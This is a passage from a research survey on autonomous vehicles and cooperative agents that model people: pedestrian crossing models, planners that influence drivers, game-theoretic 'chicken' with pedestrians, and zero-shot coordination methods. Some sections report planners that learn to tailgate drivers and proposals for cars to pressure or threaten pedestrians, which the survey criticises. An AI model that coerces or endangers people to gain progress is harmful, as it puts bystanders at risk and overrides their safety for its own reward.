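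The data came from 20 people wearing virtual-reality headsets, who pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Each saw a car approach in 14 different ways, at 25 or 50 km/h and initially 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 seconds away, which gave 280 trials. The car braked to a stop in eight of the 14 approaches. Wang compared four versions of the model by how far their predicted starting times were from the observed ones:

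| Version of the model | Average error in starting time |
|---|---|
| Perfect vision, no dislike of looming | 2.90 s |
| Noisy vision only | 1.30 s |
| Dislike of looming only | 0.94 s |
| Noisy vision and dislike of looming | 0.34 s |

In the version with perfect vision and no dislike of looming, simulated pedestrians crossed at once whenever they could get over safely, even with only 2.3 seconds. Only the version with both imperfect vision and a dislike of looming reproduced all four habits. The fit is close for a model with only two fitted numbers per person, but Wang fitted and scored it on the same trials, so the error for a new pedestrian could be larger.

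Earlier researchers attributed people's greater willingness to cross in front of faster cars to a bias in judging arrival times. In Wang's model, it is a sensible response to noisy vision. Wang suggests that, for the same time gap, a slower car's arrival time is harder to estimate consistently, so a careful pedestrian waits. This explanation is less certain than the model's fit to the data, because in Wang's second study a simulated pedestrian with perfect vision also accepted more gaps in front of faster cars.

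That study extended the model from pressing a button to walking, with a penalty for the effort of changing speed. In the experiment, the gap, the car's speed, darkness and similar factors had 19 statistically significant effects on how people crossed, and the full model reproduced 13 of them. But the simulated pedestrians collided with a car in 2.7 per cent of trials, compared with 0.2 per cent for the participants. Anyone using the model to estimate danger would have to correct for this difference.

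The third study used encounters from real traffic. A simulated pedestrian and a simulated driver learned together, both with noisy vision and limits on their movement. Starting from the positions in each real encounter, they deviated from the recorded paths by 2.87 m on average. The average error was 5.17 m for the same pair without those limits and 5.92 m for the imitation network that never braked for pedestrians. The comparison favours computational rationality when data are scarce, but a network trained on a large dataset would be much harder to outperform.

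The model also has a serious weakness in encounters where the real car went first. It usually had the pedestrian go first instead, and when its car did go first, it drove more aggressively than the real driver. A planner can tolerate an error of a metre or two in a distant pedestrian's position more easily than a mistake about who will give way.

### What positions and speeds leave out

Wang's crossing model needs only positions and speeds, which a car's sensors can readily measure. But if two people approach the same kerb at the same speed, one watching the car and the other reading a phone, a forecast based only on their movements is identical for both until one of them steps out. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that trajectory prediction cannot explain why people act, and that reasoning about their mental states could help in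 rare situations. Cuzzolin also regards it as an open question how such reasoning can make up for missing observations when it has to be learned from observation.

Attention is the easiest of these hidden factors to look for, because it leaves visible signs. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) describes the Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) dataset, which covers the cues that pedestrians give before they cross. *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (2026) trains one network on images of pedestrians' whole bodies and another on their faces, and finds that the face better indicates whether someone is attentive. In an earlier attempt, guessing where the head was improved the results only slightly. Even a perfect detector would leave some doubt about what a look means. Crosato and colleagues note that pedestrians sometimes look at an approaching vehicle to assert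 their right of way, so a person who has seen the car may still step out.

A driver's behaviour can also reveal something the automated car cannot see. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes a junction where a building blocks the automated car's view to the left. A driver on the main road, coming from the right, slows to a rolling stop. The automated car infers that the driver is giving way to a vehicle behind the building, and stops too. In a similar scene, another driver stops for a long time with nothing visible ahead. The car concludes that a hidden vehicle is blocking the way, and uses the gap to turn. The reasoning is the same as in inverse reinforcement learning, except that the car infers the scene rather than the driver's preferences. It depends on the driver having a good reason to stop. If the driver has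 stalled or is looking at a phone, the inference is wrong, and the mistake is much more dangerous when it leads the car to move than when it leads the car to wait.

Pedestrians behave differently in a group than alone, even when the gap is the same. Prédhumeau and colleagues report that people walking together usually avoid a car as a group, but separate to save themselves if a collision is imminent. A car that forecasts their movements as if they were strangers might drive between a parent and a child. Prédhumeau and colleagues' model includes groups, whereas Wang's simulations have only one pedestrian at a time.

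A pedestrian's beliefs about the car are harder to observe. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) explains that people first judge a car's intention from its speed and distance, and in ambiguous situations look for eye contact or a wave from the driver. A driverless car offers neither, so some designs use a light to signal that the car is yielding. In Wang's second experiment, people who had waited for the car to slow down started crossing about 0.6 seconds sooner when it showed such a light. The simulated pedestrian received the light as an input but did not reproduce this effect.

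*DriveMind* (2026) shows how a program can keep track of uncertain beliefs. The program weights several descriptions of what may be happening on the road, revises the weights as new images arrive, and combines the descriptions to choose an action. It fails mainly when it revises the weights too late or has too little visual evidence. These are the car's beliefs about the scene, but predicting whether a pedestrian will step out also requires estimating what that person expects the car to do.

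Those expectations may change with experience. Prédhumeau and colleagues cite three experiments in which people behaved around an apparently driverless vehicle much as they would around an ordinary one. But such studies record first encounters, and people who meet cautious robotaxis every day may learn that they can make the vehicles stop by stepping out.

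## Planning when the robot's movement changes what people do

A car that moves over can cause the driver behind to slow down, and pedestrians can learn to step out in front of a car that always stops. Both are examples of influence, in which a robot's actions change a person's behaviour. A planner that treats people's paths as fixed cannot use the first effect or guard against the second.

### Planning around the person's best response

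Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, put influence into a car's planner as one optimisation nested inside another. For each plan r that the car considers, the inner problem finds the driver's best response:

h*(r) = the plan h that maximises W(s, h, r; θ)

The outer problem then picks the car's own plan, taking that response into account:

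r* = the plan r that maximises R(s, r, h*(r))

As before, s is the current situation and W is the driver's total reward, with weights θ learned through inverse reinforcement learning. R is the car's total reward.

Trying every possible plan would take too long, so the car starts with one plan and improves it in small steps. At each step it needs to know how much the driver's response would shift if the plan changed slightly. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, derives this from the driver's reward. When h and r are single numbers, the formula is

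shift in h* per unit of r = −(∂²W/∂h∂r) / (∂²W/∂h²)

Suppose r is how far the car has moved into the driver's lane, from 0 to 1, and h is how much the driver slows down, in metres per second. The driver chooses h to maximize W = 4rh − h²/2, where 4rh is the safety gained by slowing and h²/2 is the annoyance of losing speed. The best choice is h = 4r, so the planner expects the driver to slow by 2 m/s for a car halfway into the lane and by 4 m/s for one fully in it. For a driver who is looking at a phone, the safety term is zero, so the car's movement won't make them slow down.

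Ten licensed drivers tried the system in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a view from above. In some runs, the car's reward included a bonus for affecting the driver in a particular way. When the bonus was for slowing the driver down, the car pulled in front and the driver braked. To make the driver change lanes, it blocked two lanes and left the third open. At an intersection, it backed up slightly, and more drivers went first. Nobody had programmed these movements as signals. The drivers reacted in the intended direction, but their reactions did not match the model exactly.

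Comparing a car that had a bonus for influencing people with one that did not gives good evidence that a car can influence drivers in a simulator, but it does not measure how much a model of influence helps in ordinary driving. On that point, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that the nested planner was more efficient than one that treated the driver as a moving obstacle.

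### The car as leader

The nested planner makes the car a leader and the driver a follower, who takes the car's plan as given. In a simultaneous game, each chooses without knowing the other's choice. The difference matters even in a very simple merge. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

| | Driver slows | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges ahead | Car 2, driver 1 | Car −10, driver −10 |
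| Car waits | Car 0, driver 0 | Car 1, driver 2 |

If the car leads and merges ahead, the driver's best response is to slow, which gives the car a payoff of 2. If the car waits, the driver holds speed and the car gets 1. The car therefore always merges ahead. If both choose simultaneously, the game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. In one the car goes first, and in the other the driver does. The payoffs alone don't determine which will happen, but assuming that the car leads always gives the one that favours the car. Human drivers in Siebinga and colleagues' balanced merges showed no such preference for one side.

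Sadigh made this simplification because the full game takes too much computation to solve when neither side knows the other's reward, and because people don't work out equilibria in everyday driving. A driver can also guess what the car will do over the next few moments from what it is already doing. Sadigh acknowledges that the model would fail against an adversary.

*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) raises a different objection, that a car rewarded only for its own progress becomes selfish under this scheme and gives up its preferred plan only if the driver's best response would cause a collision. Its alternative is a joint reward, with a "selfishness factor" that sets how much the driver's interests count. In a study with 21 people and six settings of this factor, both vehicles merged sooner when the factor balanced the car's reward with the driver's.

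A planner that looks further ahead may find less polite ways to influence people. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), a short-horizon planner tried to overtake a simulated driver but braked and stayed behind. A planner that also solved a game over a longer horizon completed the manoeuvre, and one of its strategies was to tailgate the driver until they changed lanes. Tailgating is predictable when a car is rewarded for progress and has a model of how people react to pressure. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) addresses this by making the car consider the inconvenience it causes other drivers.

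Solving the nested problem takes a lot of computation even with one driver. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), each automated car therefore models its influence on a single driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. Such a car could correctly predict that the driver beside it will brake, but would miss how that braking affects the vehicle behind.

### What happens when the car overrates its influence

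Suppose a car moves over 10 m in front of a driver who is travelling 8 m/s faster, and then holds its speed. If the driver brakes at a steady rate a, the gap shrinks by

8² / 2a metres

before the two speeds match. At 4 m/s² the gap shrinks by 8 m, which leaves 2 m to spare. At 3 m/s² the driver would need 10.7 m and would hit the car. A planner that expects 4 and gets 3 has therefore chosen a collision, unless it notices in time to accelerate or move back. Reaction time would make the outcome worse.

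The planner's search makes errors in predicting people's reactions more likely to matter. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) divides existing methods into an optimiser and a model of how the person will react, and notes that the optimiser selects behaviour for which the model predicts a reaction that benefits the robot. The optimiser will therefore also tend to select plans for which the model is too optimistic.

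One remedy is to find out what kind of driver is there before relying on them. Sadigh gave the car an extra reward for reducing its uncertainty about whether the driver was attentive or distracted:

R + λ × (uncertainty before − uncertainty after)

The weight λ sets how much this information counts in the car's choice of action. Suppose the car initially estimates a 50 per cent chance that the driver is attentive, and that 80 per cent of attentive drivers slow down when a car edges towards their lane, compared with 20 per cent of distracted ones. If the driver slows, the estimate rises to 80 per cent, and if not, it falls to 20 per cent. The car would gain very little information by staying in its own lane, because both kinds of driver would carry on as before.

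Eight people drove in the simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car identified their state more accurately when it probed them than when it only watched. It edged towards both attentive and distracted drivers, but moved back from the distracted ones. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020), the car likewise abandons a merge if it senses that the driver is distracted. In these tests, the car chose between only two types of driver, and the probe was safe only because the car could still retreat. A driver who fits neither type, such as one who sees the car and speeds up to block it, could mislead the planner.

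### A controlled comparison of the three approaches

Swamy and colleagues used their merge behind the two trucks to measure how much a theory of mind helps. They simulated the human driver with a program that behaved exactly as the theory-of-mind model assumed. This driver would make room, so the best plan was to merge ahead.

Both kinds of human model began with recordings of the driver alone on the road, so they could predict lane keeping and acceleration but had no examples of the driver reacting to another car. The researchers then added different kinds of data. Off-policy data came from encounters in which the car drove near the person at constant speed. On-policy data came from encounters in which the car followed the plans it was currently learning to make. The model-free method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method.

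| Method | Data added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind model | Off-policy | Merged ahead from the start and improved with data |
| Black-box model | Off-policy | Never learned to merge ahead |
| Black-box model | On-policy | Never learned to merge ahead |
| Black-box model | On-policy, plus examples of the best possible driving | Caught up in reward, with about ten times the data |
| Model-free PPO | Its own trial and error | Did not match the others, with several orders of magnitude more data |

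The two human models made very similar predictions at the start, but differed in how those predictions changed when the car changed its plan. The theory-of-mind model already included a dislike of being close to other cars, so it predicted a different response if the car merged ahead of the person. The black-box model's predictions of the person's movements barely changed with the car's plan, and the planner chose to wait.

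On-policy data could not correct this, because the car always waited and so never recorded what happened when it pulled in front. Without such recordings, the model could not predict that the driver would make room, so the car went on waiting. The extra examples of ideal driving broke this cycle, but the researchers produced them by planning with the exact model that controlled the simulated driver, and no designer has such a model of a real driver. It is also unclear how fully that version caught up, since the paper states that it reached the theory-of-mind planner's performance but also that on average it let the person pass before merging.

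PPO had disadvantages unrelated to modeling people. The other planners had the car's equations of motion, while PPO had to learn how the car moved as well as how the driver reacted. The researchers used the default settings, and the random variation PPO uses to explore may have been poorly suited to a merge that needed precise control. The large gap in data therefore doesn't measure what a policy loses by having no explicit model of people.

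#### When the assumptions were wrong

The first test favoured the theory-of-mind model as much as possible, so Swamy and colleagues altered the simulated driver in eight ways. One version had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, and one swerved away if the automated car angled even slightly towards its lane. Another simulated panic by stopping when a car came within two car lengths behind it. An "aggressive" version tried to stay in front of the automated car. The researchers left PPO out of these tests.

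The theory-of-mind planner still did better with little data. With many more examples, the black-box planner caught up in most cases but did not overtake it. This is weak support for theory of mind, because the reason was a prediction error that happened to help. With the aggressive driver, the theory-of-mind model wrongly predicted that the person would slow down, so the car forced its way in. An accurate forecast would have made waiting look better over the planner's short horizon of five steps, but the forced merge earned more reward over the whole run. The wrong prediction offset the short horizon here, but with a different road or reward the two errors together could have caused a crash.

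The researchers also took models trained on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones without retraining. The theory-of-mind model usually transferred better, partly because several alterations made the driver slower and the merge easier.

These results come from one manoeuvre and one set of simulated drivers. Swamy and colleagues expect that black-box models would usually do better eventually, given enough of the right data, and they suggest combining the two kinds of model. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that more recordings did not help the black-box model when none of them showed the car cutting in close. Recordings of human drivers merging in front of one another might fill that gap. In a later simulation, Mustafa and colleagues' planner completed more merges by predicting responses to each movement it might make, but the other drivers were also simulated.

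### When people exploit a car that always yields

In the payoff table above, a driver who is certain the car will wait does best by holding speed. A car that always yields therefore makes everyone else the leader. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes an automated minibus that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people learned that it stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it. Some pedestrians did so for fun, and the commuters on board had to wait.

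Physics limits this freedom. As Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* notes, pedestrians can cross with impunity only where the car can see them in time to brake. Camara and Fox, in *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*, give the distance a vehicle needs to stop as

d = vt + v² / 2μg

where v is its speed, t its reaction time, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of one second and friction of 0.7, a car needs about 28 m at 50 km/h but only 7 m at 18 km/h. Pedestrians can therefore exploit a yielding car most easily on slow, busy streets.

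#### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both do much worse. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned it into a model of a car and a pedestrian whose paths cross, which they call Sequential Chicken. The paths are rows of squares, and on each turn both sides choose at the same moment to advance one square or two. They cannot steer or signal. The payoffs are

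- −T × U_time for a side that gets through after T turns, where U_time is the value of one turn
- U_crash, a large negative number, for both sides if they collide

The solution works backwards from the crossing point. If the car is y squares away and the pedestrian is x squares away, the next position is (y − 1, x − 1), (y − 1, x − 2), (y − 2, x − 1) or (y − 2, x − 2). Once the values of these four positions are known, the current turn is an ordinary two-by-two game.

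Fox and colleagues found that the best strategy for both sides includes some chance of a collision. The merge payoff table shows why if we replace the driver with a pedestrian. Let q be the probability that the other side goes. Going earns 2(1 − q) − 10q on average, and waiting earns q. These are equal when q = 2/13, or about 15 per cent. If both sides go with that probability, they collide in 2.4 per cent of encounters. If the payoff for a crash is −1,000 instead of −10, the collision rate falls to about four in a million but never reaches zero. If the car never went, the pedestrian would have no reason to wait.

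#### Experiments with the game

To use the model, a car needs an estimate of how much people value saving time relative to avoiding a crash. In Camara and colleagues' first experiment, eight pairs played Sequential Chicken as a board game, starting ten squares from the crossing. In three games, they were told to cross quickly and avoid a collision. In the other three, they played for chocolate: the first to cross won two, the second won one, and neither won any if they crashed. The players cared more about time than about crashing, and they crashed more often when playing for chocolate. The researchers suspect that the players were just trying to win.

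In later experiments, pairs of people walked across each other's paths in a laboratory. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review of this research, reports that 11 per cent of the participants' actions departed from the model's best strategy. In the fitted model, a crash was only as bad as about three seconds of delay, presumably because nobody expected to get hurt.

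In virtual-reality studies, participants faced a simulated car. Camara, Dickinson and Merat (2019), in *Towards game theoretic AV controllers*, estimated that people valued avoiding a collision about eight times as much as saving 0.02 seconds. Taken literally, this means avoiding a collision was worth 0.16 seconds of delay. The 2022 review describes a virtual-reality result in which people would accept almost unlimited delay to avoid a crash. Estimates this far apart cannot be used to decide how often a car should refuse to yield. The participants had also not learned to expect a car that always gives way. In two of the experiments by Camara, Dickinson and colleagues (2020), most of them did not expect the car to stop.

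#### Objections to a car that threatens people

Taken literally, the model requires the car to occasionally hit someone on purpose. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* rejects this as unethical and warns that the law might treat a death as murder, because the programmers would have planned for it. Engineers also have a professional duty to keep the public safe, and there is almost no precedent for a civilian machine that deliberately harms people, even if others benefit.

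The proposed alternative is for the car to impose a milder penalty more often, such as sounding the horn, spraying water at people who block the way, or driving close enough to make them uncomfortable. For the last of these, Camara and Fox calculate a "trust zone", the range of distances at which the car can still stop in time but the pedestrian can no longer get clear unless the car slows down. For a car 1.8 m wide at 18 km/h and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s, each with a reaction time of one second, the zone runs from about 7 to 11 m. A car that enters this zone before braking puts pressure on the pedestrian without having to hit anyone.

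This still uses fear as a penalty and leaves less safety margin if the brakes are faulty or the road is wet. According to the 2022 review, the legal status of even small penalties is unclear. The review compares them to a Facebook experiment that drew wide criticism in 2014 for making some users sad by showing them negative news without their consent. *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Pedestrian–AV Interaction Modeling* describes building limits on acceptable behaviour into the car's decision-making as a common way to handle conflicts between ethical values.

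A threat also deters only people who notice it. Someone reading a phone, or a child chasing a ball, faces the risk but cannot respond to the warning. To spare them that risk, the car would have to tell them apart from people who are testing it. According to the 2022 review, European data protection law requires consent to model identifiable individuals, and predictions based on age, gender or clothing may conflict with equality law.

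## Cooperating with a partner never met before

A pedestrian and a driver who both want to go first have a conflict of interest. Teammates want the same thing, but they can still get in each other's way if there are several good ways to work together and each has learned a different one.

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each moves to its own left or its own right. If both go left or both go right, they pass each other and score 1. Otherwise they block each other and score 0. "Keep left" and "keep right" are equally good conventions. In self-play, a robot that goes right with probability p meets a copy that does the same, so its average score is

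p² + (1 − p)²

The chance that the robots pass each other is lowest at p = ½, where they pass half the time, and reaches 1 at p = 0 and p = 1. A training run that starts slightly above one half therefore moves towards "always right", and one that starts slightly below moves towards "always left". Either way, the robot ends training with a perfect score, but two robots from separate runs settle on the same side only half the time. More training cannot help, because neither robot has any errors left to correct.

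When several conventions would each work if everyone followed them, game theorists call the choice among them equilibrium selection. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) give the example of cars from different manufacturers that meet in traffic without having agreed whether to drive on the left or the right. People can rely on law, custom or what they expect others to find obvious. Two friends who lose each other in New York might pick the same meeting place this way. A program trained through self-play, by practicing with copies of itself, has no reason to prefer the convention a person would find obvious.

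The number of conventions grows quickly with the size of the team. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, used a task in which four agents start at the centre of a small grid and must each reach a different goal, which gives 24 ways to assign the goals. Agents trained by self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves but only 77 when teamed with agents from other training runs.

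### Measuring cooperation with strangers

In a cross-play test, researchers pair agents that did not train together. Let J(A, B) be the average score of policies A and B as partners, and let π₁ to πₙ come from n separate training runs. Then

- self-play score = the average of J(πᵢ, πᵢ)
- cross-play score = the average of J(πᵢ, πⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j

For the corridor robots, the self-play score is 1 and the expected cross-play score is ½.

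Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a new partner without practicing together first. In Hu and colleagues' strict version, the designers may agree on a training method but not on the policies it produces, and both partners have trained to work with strangers. Many later studies use the term for cooperation with any new partner, including a person.

Most studies measure cross-play by pairing agents from different runs of the same method. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, call a good score on this test necessary but not sufficient for cooperating with new partners. Agents that fail it are unlikely to cooperate with anyone else, but agents that pass may all have a habit that no outsider shares.

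#### Overcooked and Hanabi

In the research version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks in a small grid kitchen put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. One kitchen is a narrow ring, where the cooks block each other unless they go round in the same direction. Patrick Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that at the same corner of this ring, some separately trained agents went clockwise and others anticlockwise. In Kang and colleagues' tests in this kitchen, agents trained by self-play scored 287 when paired with copies of themselves and 41 when paired with separately trained agents (cross-play).

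In the original game, both cooks can see the whole kitchen. *OvercookedV2* (2025) limits how far they can see, gives them different information and randomises where they start. In a kitchen named Demo Cook Simple, only one cook can see the recipe. The other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot (*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2026). A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a badly matched pair can finish with a negative score.

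Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They give one another hints about colours and numbers, and try to complete five stacks by playing cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a convention that self-play might produce, in which a hint of "blue" tells the partner to play the leftmost card. A new partner would take the hint to be about blue cards.

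Hanabi also shows why cross-play between agents trained by the same method is not a sufficient test. Chirra and colleagues report results for agents trained with a version of self-play that encourages random exploration. These agents scored 24.5 with their own copies and 24.4 with agents from other training runs, but only 4.4 with a bot that follows conventions used by human players.

### Other-play

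Other-play trains an agent to ignore distinctions that are arbitrary. The designer supplies a list of symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game without changing how it works. In each training game, the program picks a random relabelling φ for the partner and trains the policy π to maximise

the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all the relabellings

In the corridor, the only relabelling swaps left and right. It applies half the time, so the average score is

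½ [p² + (1 − p)²] + ½ [2p(1 − p)] = ½

for every value of p. Other-play therefore cannot solve this game, and neither can any other method that treats left and right as interchangeable. It helps when there is an option that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they earn a reward only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and strangers who do this match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Other-play chooses the tenth lever and earns 0.9 with any partner trained in the same way.

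In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable. Other-play shuffles them differently for each player during training, so the agents can't rely on a private code based on "blue". Agents trained this way scored higher than self-play agents with independently trained partners and, in a preliminary test, with people.

The main weakness of this approach is that it needs a list of symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding symmetries is computationally hard. They avoid the list by training a hierarchy of players, each of which learns to play with the one below it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead has agents learn the symmetries, and reports that this raised the average cross-play score in one OvercookedV2 kitchen from 6.7 to 15.8. The list would be harder to write for real roads, where a parked car or a slope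 is enough to make left and right differ. Ignoring labels can also discard the clues that people rely on to coordinate.

### Training with a varied population

Another remedy is to let the agent practise with many kinds of partner. A widely used version, fictitious co-play, has three steps:

1. Train several agents by self-play from different random starts.
2. Save copies of each from early, middle and late in training, so that the collection includes clumsy partners as well as skilled ones.
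3. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this collection, whose policies no longer change.

Suppose a corridor robot meets the same partner ten times in a row, and half the partners it trains with always keep left while the other half always keep right. The robot has a 50% chance of choosing the correct side at the first meeting. If it then copies the partner's previous move, it averages 9.5 successful passes out of ten. But if two robots trained this way choose incompatible sides at their first meeting, each copies the other's last move, so they both switch sides and block each other again at every later meeting. The robot therefore also needs to train with partners who adapt.

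In Kang and colleagues' tests in the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, fictitious co-play raised the agent's cross-play score, earned with partners it had not trained with, from 41 to 166, but lowered its score with copies of itself from 287 to 159.

This approach depends on the collection containing partners who behave like the people the agent will meet. Designers can increase variety by adding random actions, but an agent that fumbles at random is a poor substitute for a competent cook with different habits. Kang and colleagues' method, state blocking, tries to produce competent partners with different habits. It penalises the practice partners for approaching a chosen state s̃, such as a cook standing on a particular square:

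partner's reward = ordinary reward − α / (distance from s̃ + a small constant)

The partners still have to deliver soup, so they learn another route or another division of the work. The agent that will face strangers plays half its games with its own copies and half with these partners, without being told which state they are avoiding. Blocking an essential place, such as the spot for picking up onions, would make a partner useless, so the program gradually learns to block such places less often.

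State blocking raised the cross-play score to 316 in the ring-shaped kitchen. In the task with four goals, it reached 957, compared with 236 for fictitious co-play. The researchers had to tune the method's settings, including the size of the penalty α and the number of states to block at once, separately for each environment.

### Explicit partner models

An agent can also predict what its partner will do and choose its own action accordingly. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Beiwen Zhang, Yongheng Liang and colleagues had a language model write such a policy as two sets of if-then rules. The first set predicts the partner's next job, and the second uses that prediction to choose the agent's job. If soup is ready and the partner is likely to deliver it, for example, the agent fetches onions for the next pot. After each round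 of practice, the language model reads a record of the game and rewrites the rule that seems to have caused the most trouble.

The researchers also tested a version without the prediction rules. With AI partners, it scored lower than the full version in all ten combinations of kitchen and starting role. A third version had the language model write the prediction rules first but did not use them during play. It had the best score in six of the ten. Writing the prediction rules first seems to have helped the language model write better rules for action, while relying on predictions during the game could lower the score when the AI partner was hard to predict.

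Forecasts should matter more when the agent loses sight of its partner. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to estimate where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. The possible locations spread outwards from where the agent last saw the partner, as far as the partner could have walked since. With 12 unfamiliar AI partners, this agent scored 249 in an open kitchen and 126 in a ring-shaped one, compared with 166 and 77 for the best rival. In a third kitchen, its lead was too small to be meaningful. The method also generates more varied practice partners, so the forecasts may not account for all the improvement.

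An explicit model can help only with habits it can represent. The policy tree did poorly in a kitchen where the cooks have to pass everything across a counter, because rules fitted to how one partner left onions and plates there did not suit another partner.

### Coding agents that write policies as programs

Chirra and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI could outperform these specialised training methods. They used coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and revise programs. Each agent was given the rules of a game, a way to run trial games and two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The agent could only test a draft by pairing it with copies of itself, so it had to judge which draft would work best with an unfamiliar partner. The finished program then played without help from the language model.

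The researchers ran each model six times with differently worded instructions and paired programs from different runs. The table gives average scores in two OvercookedV2 kitchens. In Test-time Simple, the cook cannot see the recipe, so the partners have to work out a way to signal it during the game.

| Method | Demo Cook Simple, own partners | Demo Cook Simple, others | Test-time Simple, own partners | Test-time Simple, others |
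|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 | 36 | 145 | −81 |
| Other-play | 149 | 47 | 121 | −3 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22 | 1 | 35 | 6 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 191 | 161 | 155 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 196 | 174 | 172 |

In Demo Cook Simple, the best earlier method was another variant of self-play, which scored 112 with others. The four strongest coding agents beat every earlier method in cross-play in all six kitchens, and programs written by different companies' models also worked well together. Weaker models did much worse. In Test-time Simple, GPT-5.6 Luna's programs scored only 8 with others.

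The coding agents also did well at Yokai, a cooperative game in which players look at face-down cards and move them to group them by colour. When players had to rely on imperfect memory, other-play scored zero. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 6.5 when paired with others, and pairs of people averaged 5.7, although the human figure comes from only 25 games.

#### How the programs adapt

Several of the programs contain explicit partner models, although nobody told the coding agents to include one. In a kitchen similar to Demo Cook Simple, one cook infers the recipe from the ingredient in its partner's hand. If the pot needs one more ingredient and the partner is carrying it, the cook waits up to six steps before fetching one itself.

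In Test-time Simple, one of GPT-6 Astra's programs signals the recipe by placing objects on counters. It keeps a list of ways the cook might interpret each pattern, with a probability for each. When the cook starts a dish, the program multiplies an interpretation's probability by 0.98 if that interpretation predicted the dish and by 0.02 if it predicted the other one. Two equally likely interpretations that predicted different dishes would then have probabilities of 98 and 2 per cent, before a small correction that keeps the program from becoming too certain. Next time, the program chooses the pattern most likely to make this cook prepare the right dish.

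The cook's program also adapts. If the signal changes while food is already in the pot, the program treats the change as a correction and revises its interpretation of the signal. This lets the programs form a convention during the game. The researchers did not test the programs without these parts, so it is unclear how much of the high score they explain.

#### Why the programs are compatible

The instruction to write for strangers mattered. When Chirra and colleagues told the same models to maximise only the self-play score, the more capable ones scored higher with copies of themselves but also had a larger gap between their self-play and cross-play scores.

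The kitchens might also have been in the models' training data. But GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six or describe the difficulty each one poses. In two kitchens the researchers designed themselves, its programs scored 66 and 77 with others, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play. Memorised solutions are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models may still share general ideas about what an action is likely to mean, as people do.

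#### Bots in place of people

Chirra and colleagues tested cooperation with human-like partners only in Hanabi, and they used bots rather than people. Some of the bots had trained on records of more than 147,000 games played by people. Another, Will-Hanabi, follows a written set of conventions popular with human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 with Will-Hanabi without a description of those conventions and 20.3 with one, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

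A human player could likewise tell a machine which conventions to use, which may be easier than having it guess them. But no live person played with any of the programs, and the paper warns against treating its results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

### Studies with live players

Researchers have tested several of the other methods with live players, also in cooking games. In Kang and colleagues' study, 40 participants played one-minute games without knowing which method controlled their partner. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens, and it had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for fluency. The agent has a component that predicts its partner's actions, but the variety of partners in training seems to have mattered more. In a test with AI partners in one kitchen, removing the prediction lowered the cross-play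 score from 168 to 142, while removing the blocked partners lowered it to 38.

The policy tree provides the most direct evidence that prediction helps with human partners, because the researchers compared versions with and without it. Twenty volunteers took part, nearly all new to Overcooked. The full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens and the version without prediction had the lowest, though not every difference was statistically significant. Using the forecast during play gave better average results than using it only to write the rules, which was the reverse of the result with AI partners. This reversal needs to be replicated because the study had so few volunteers.

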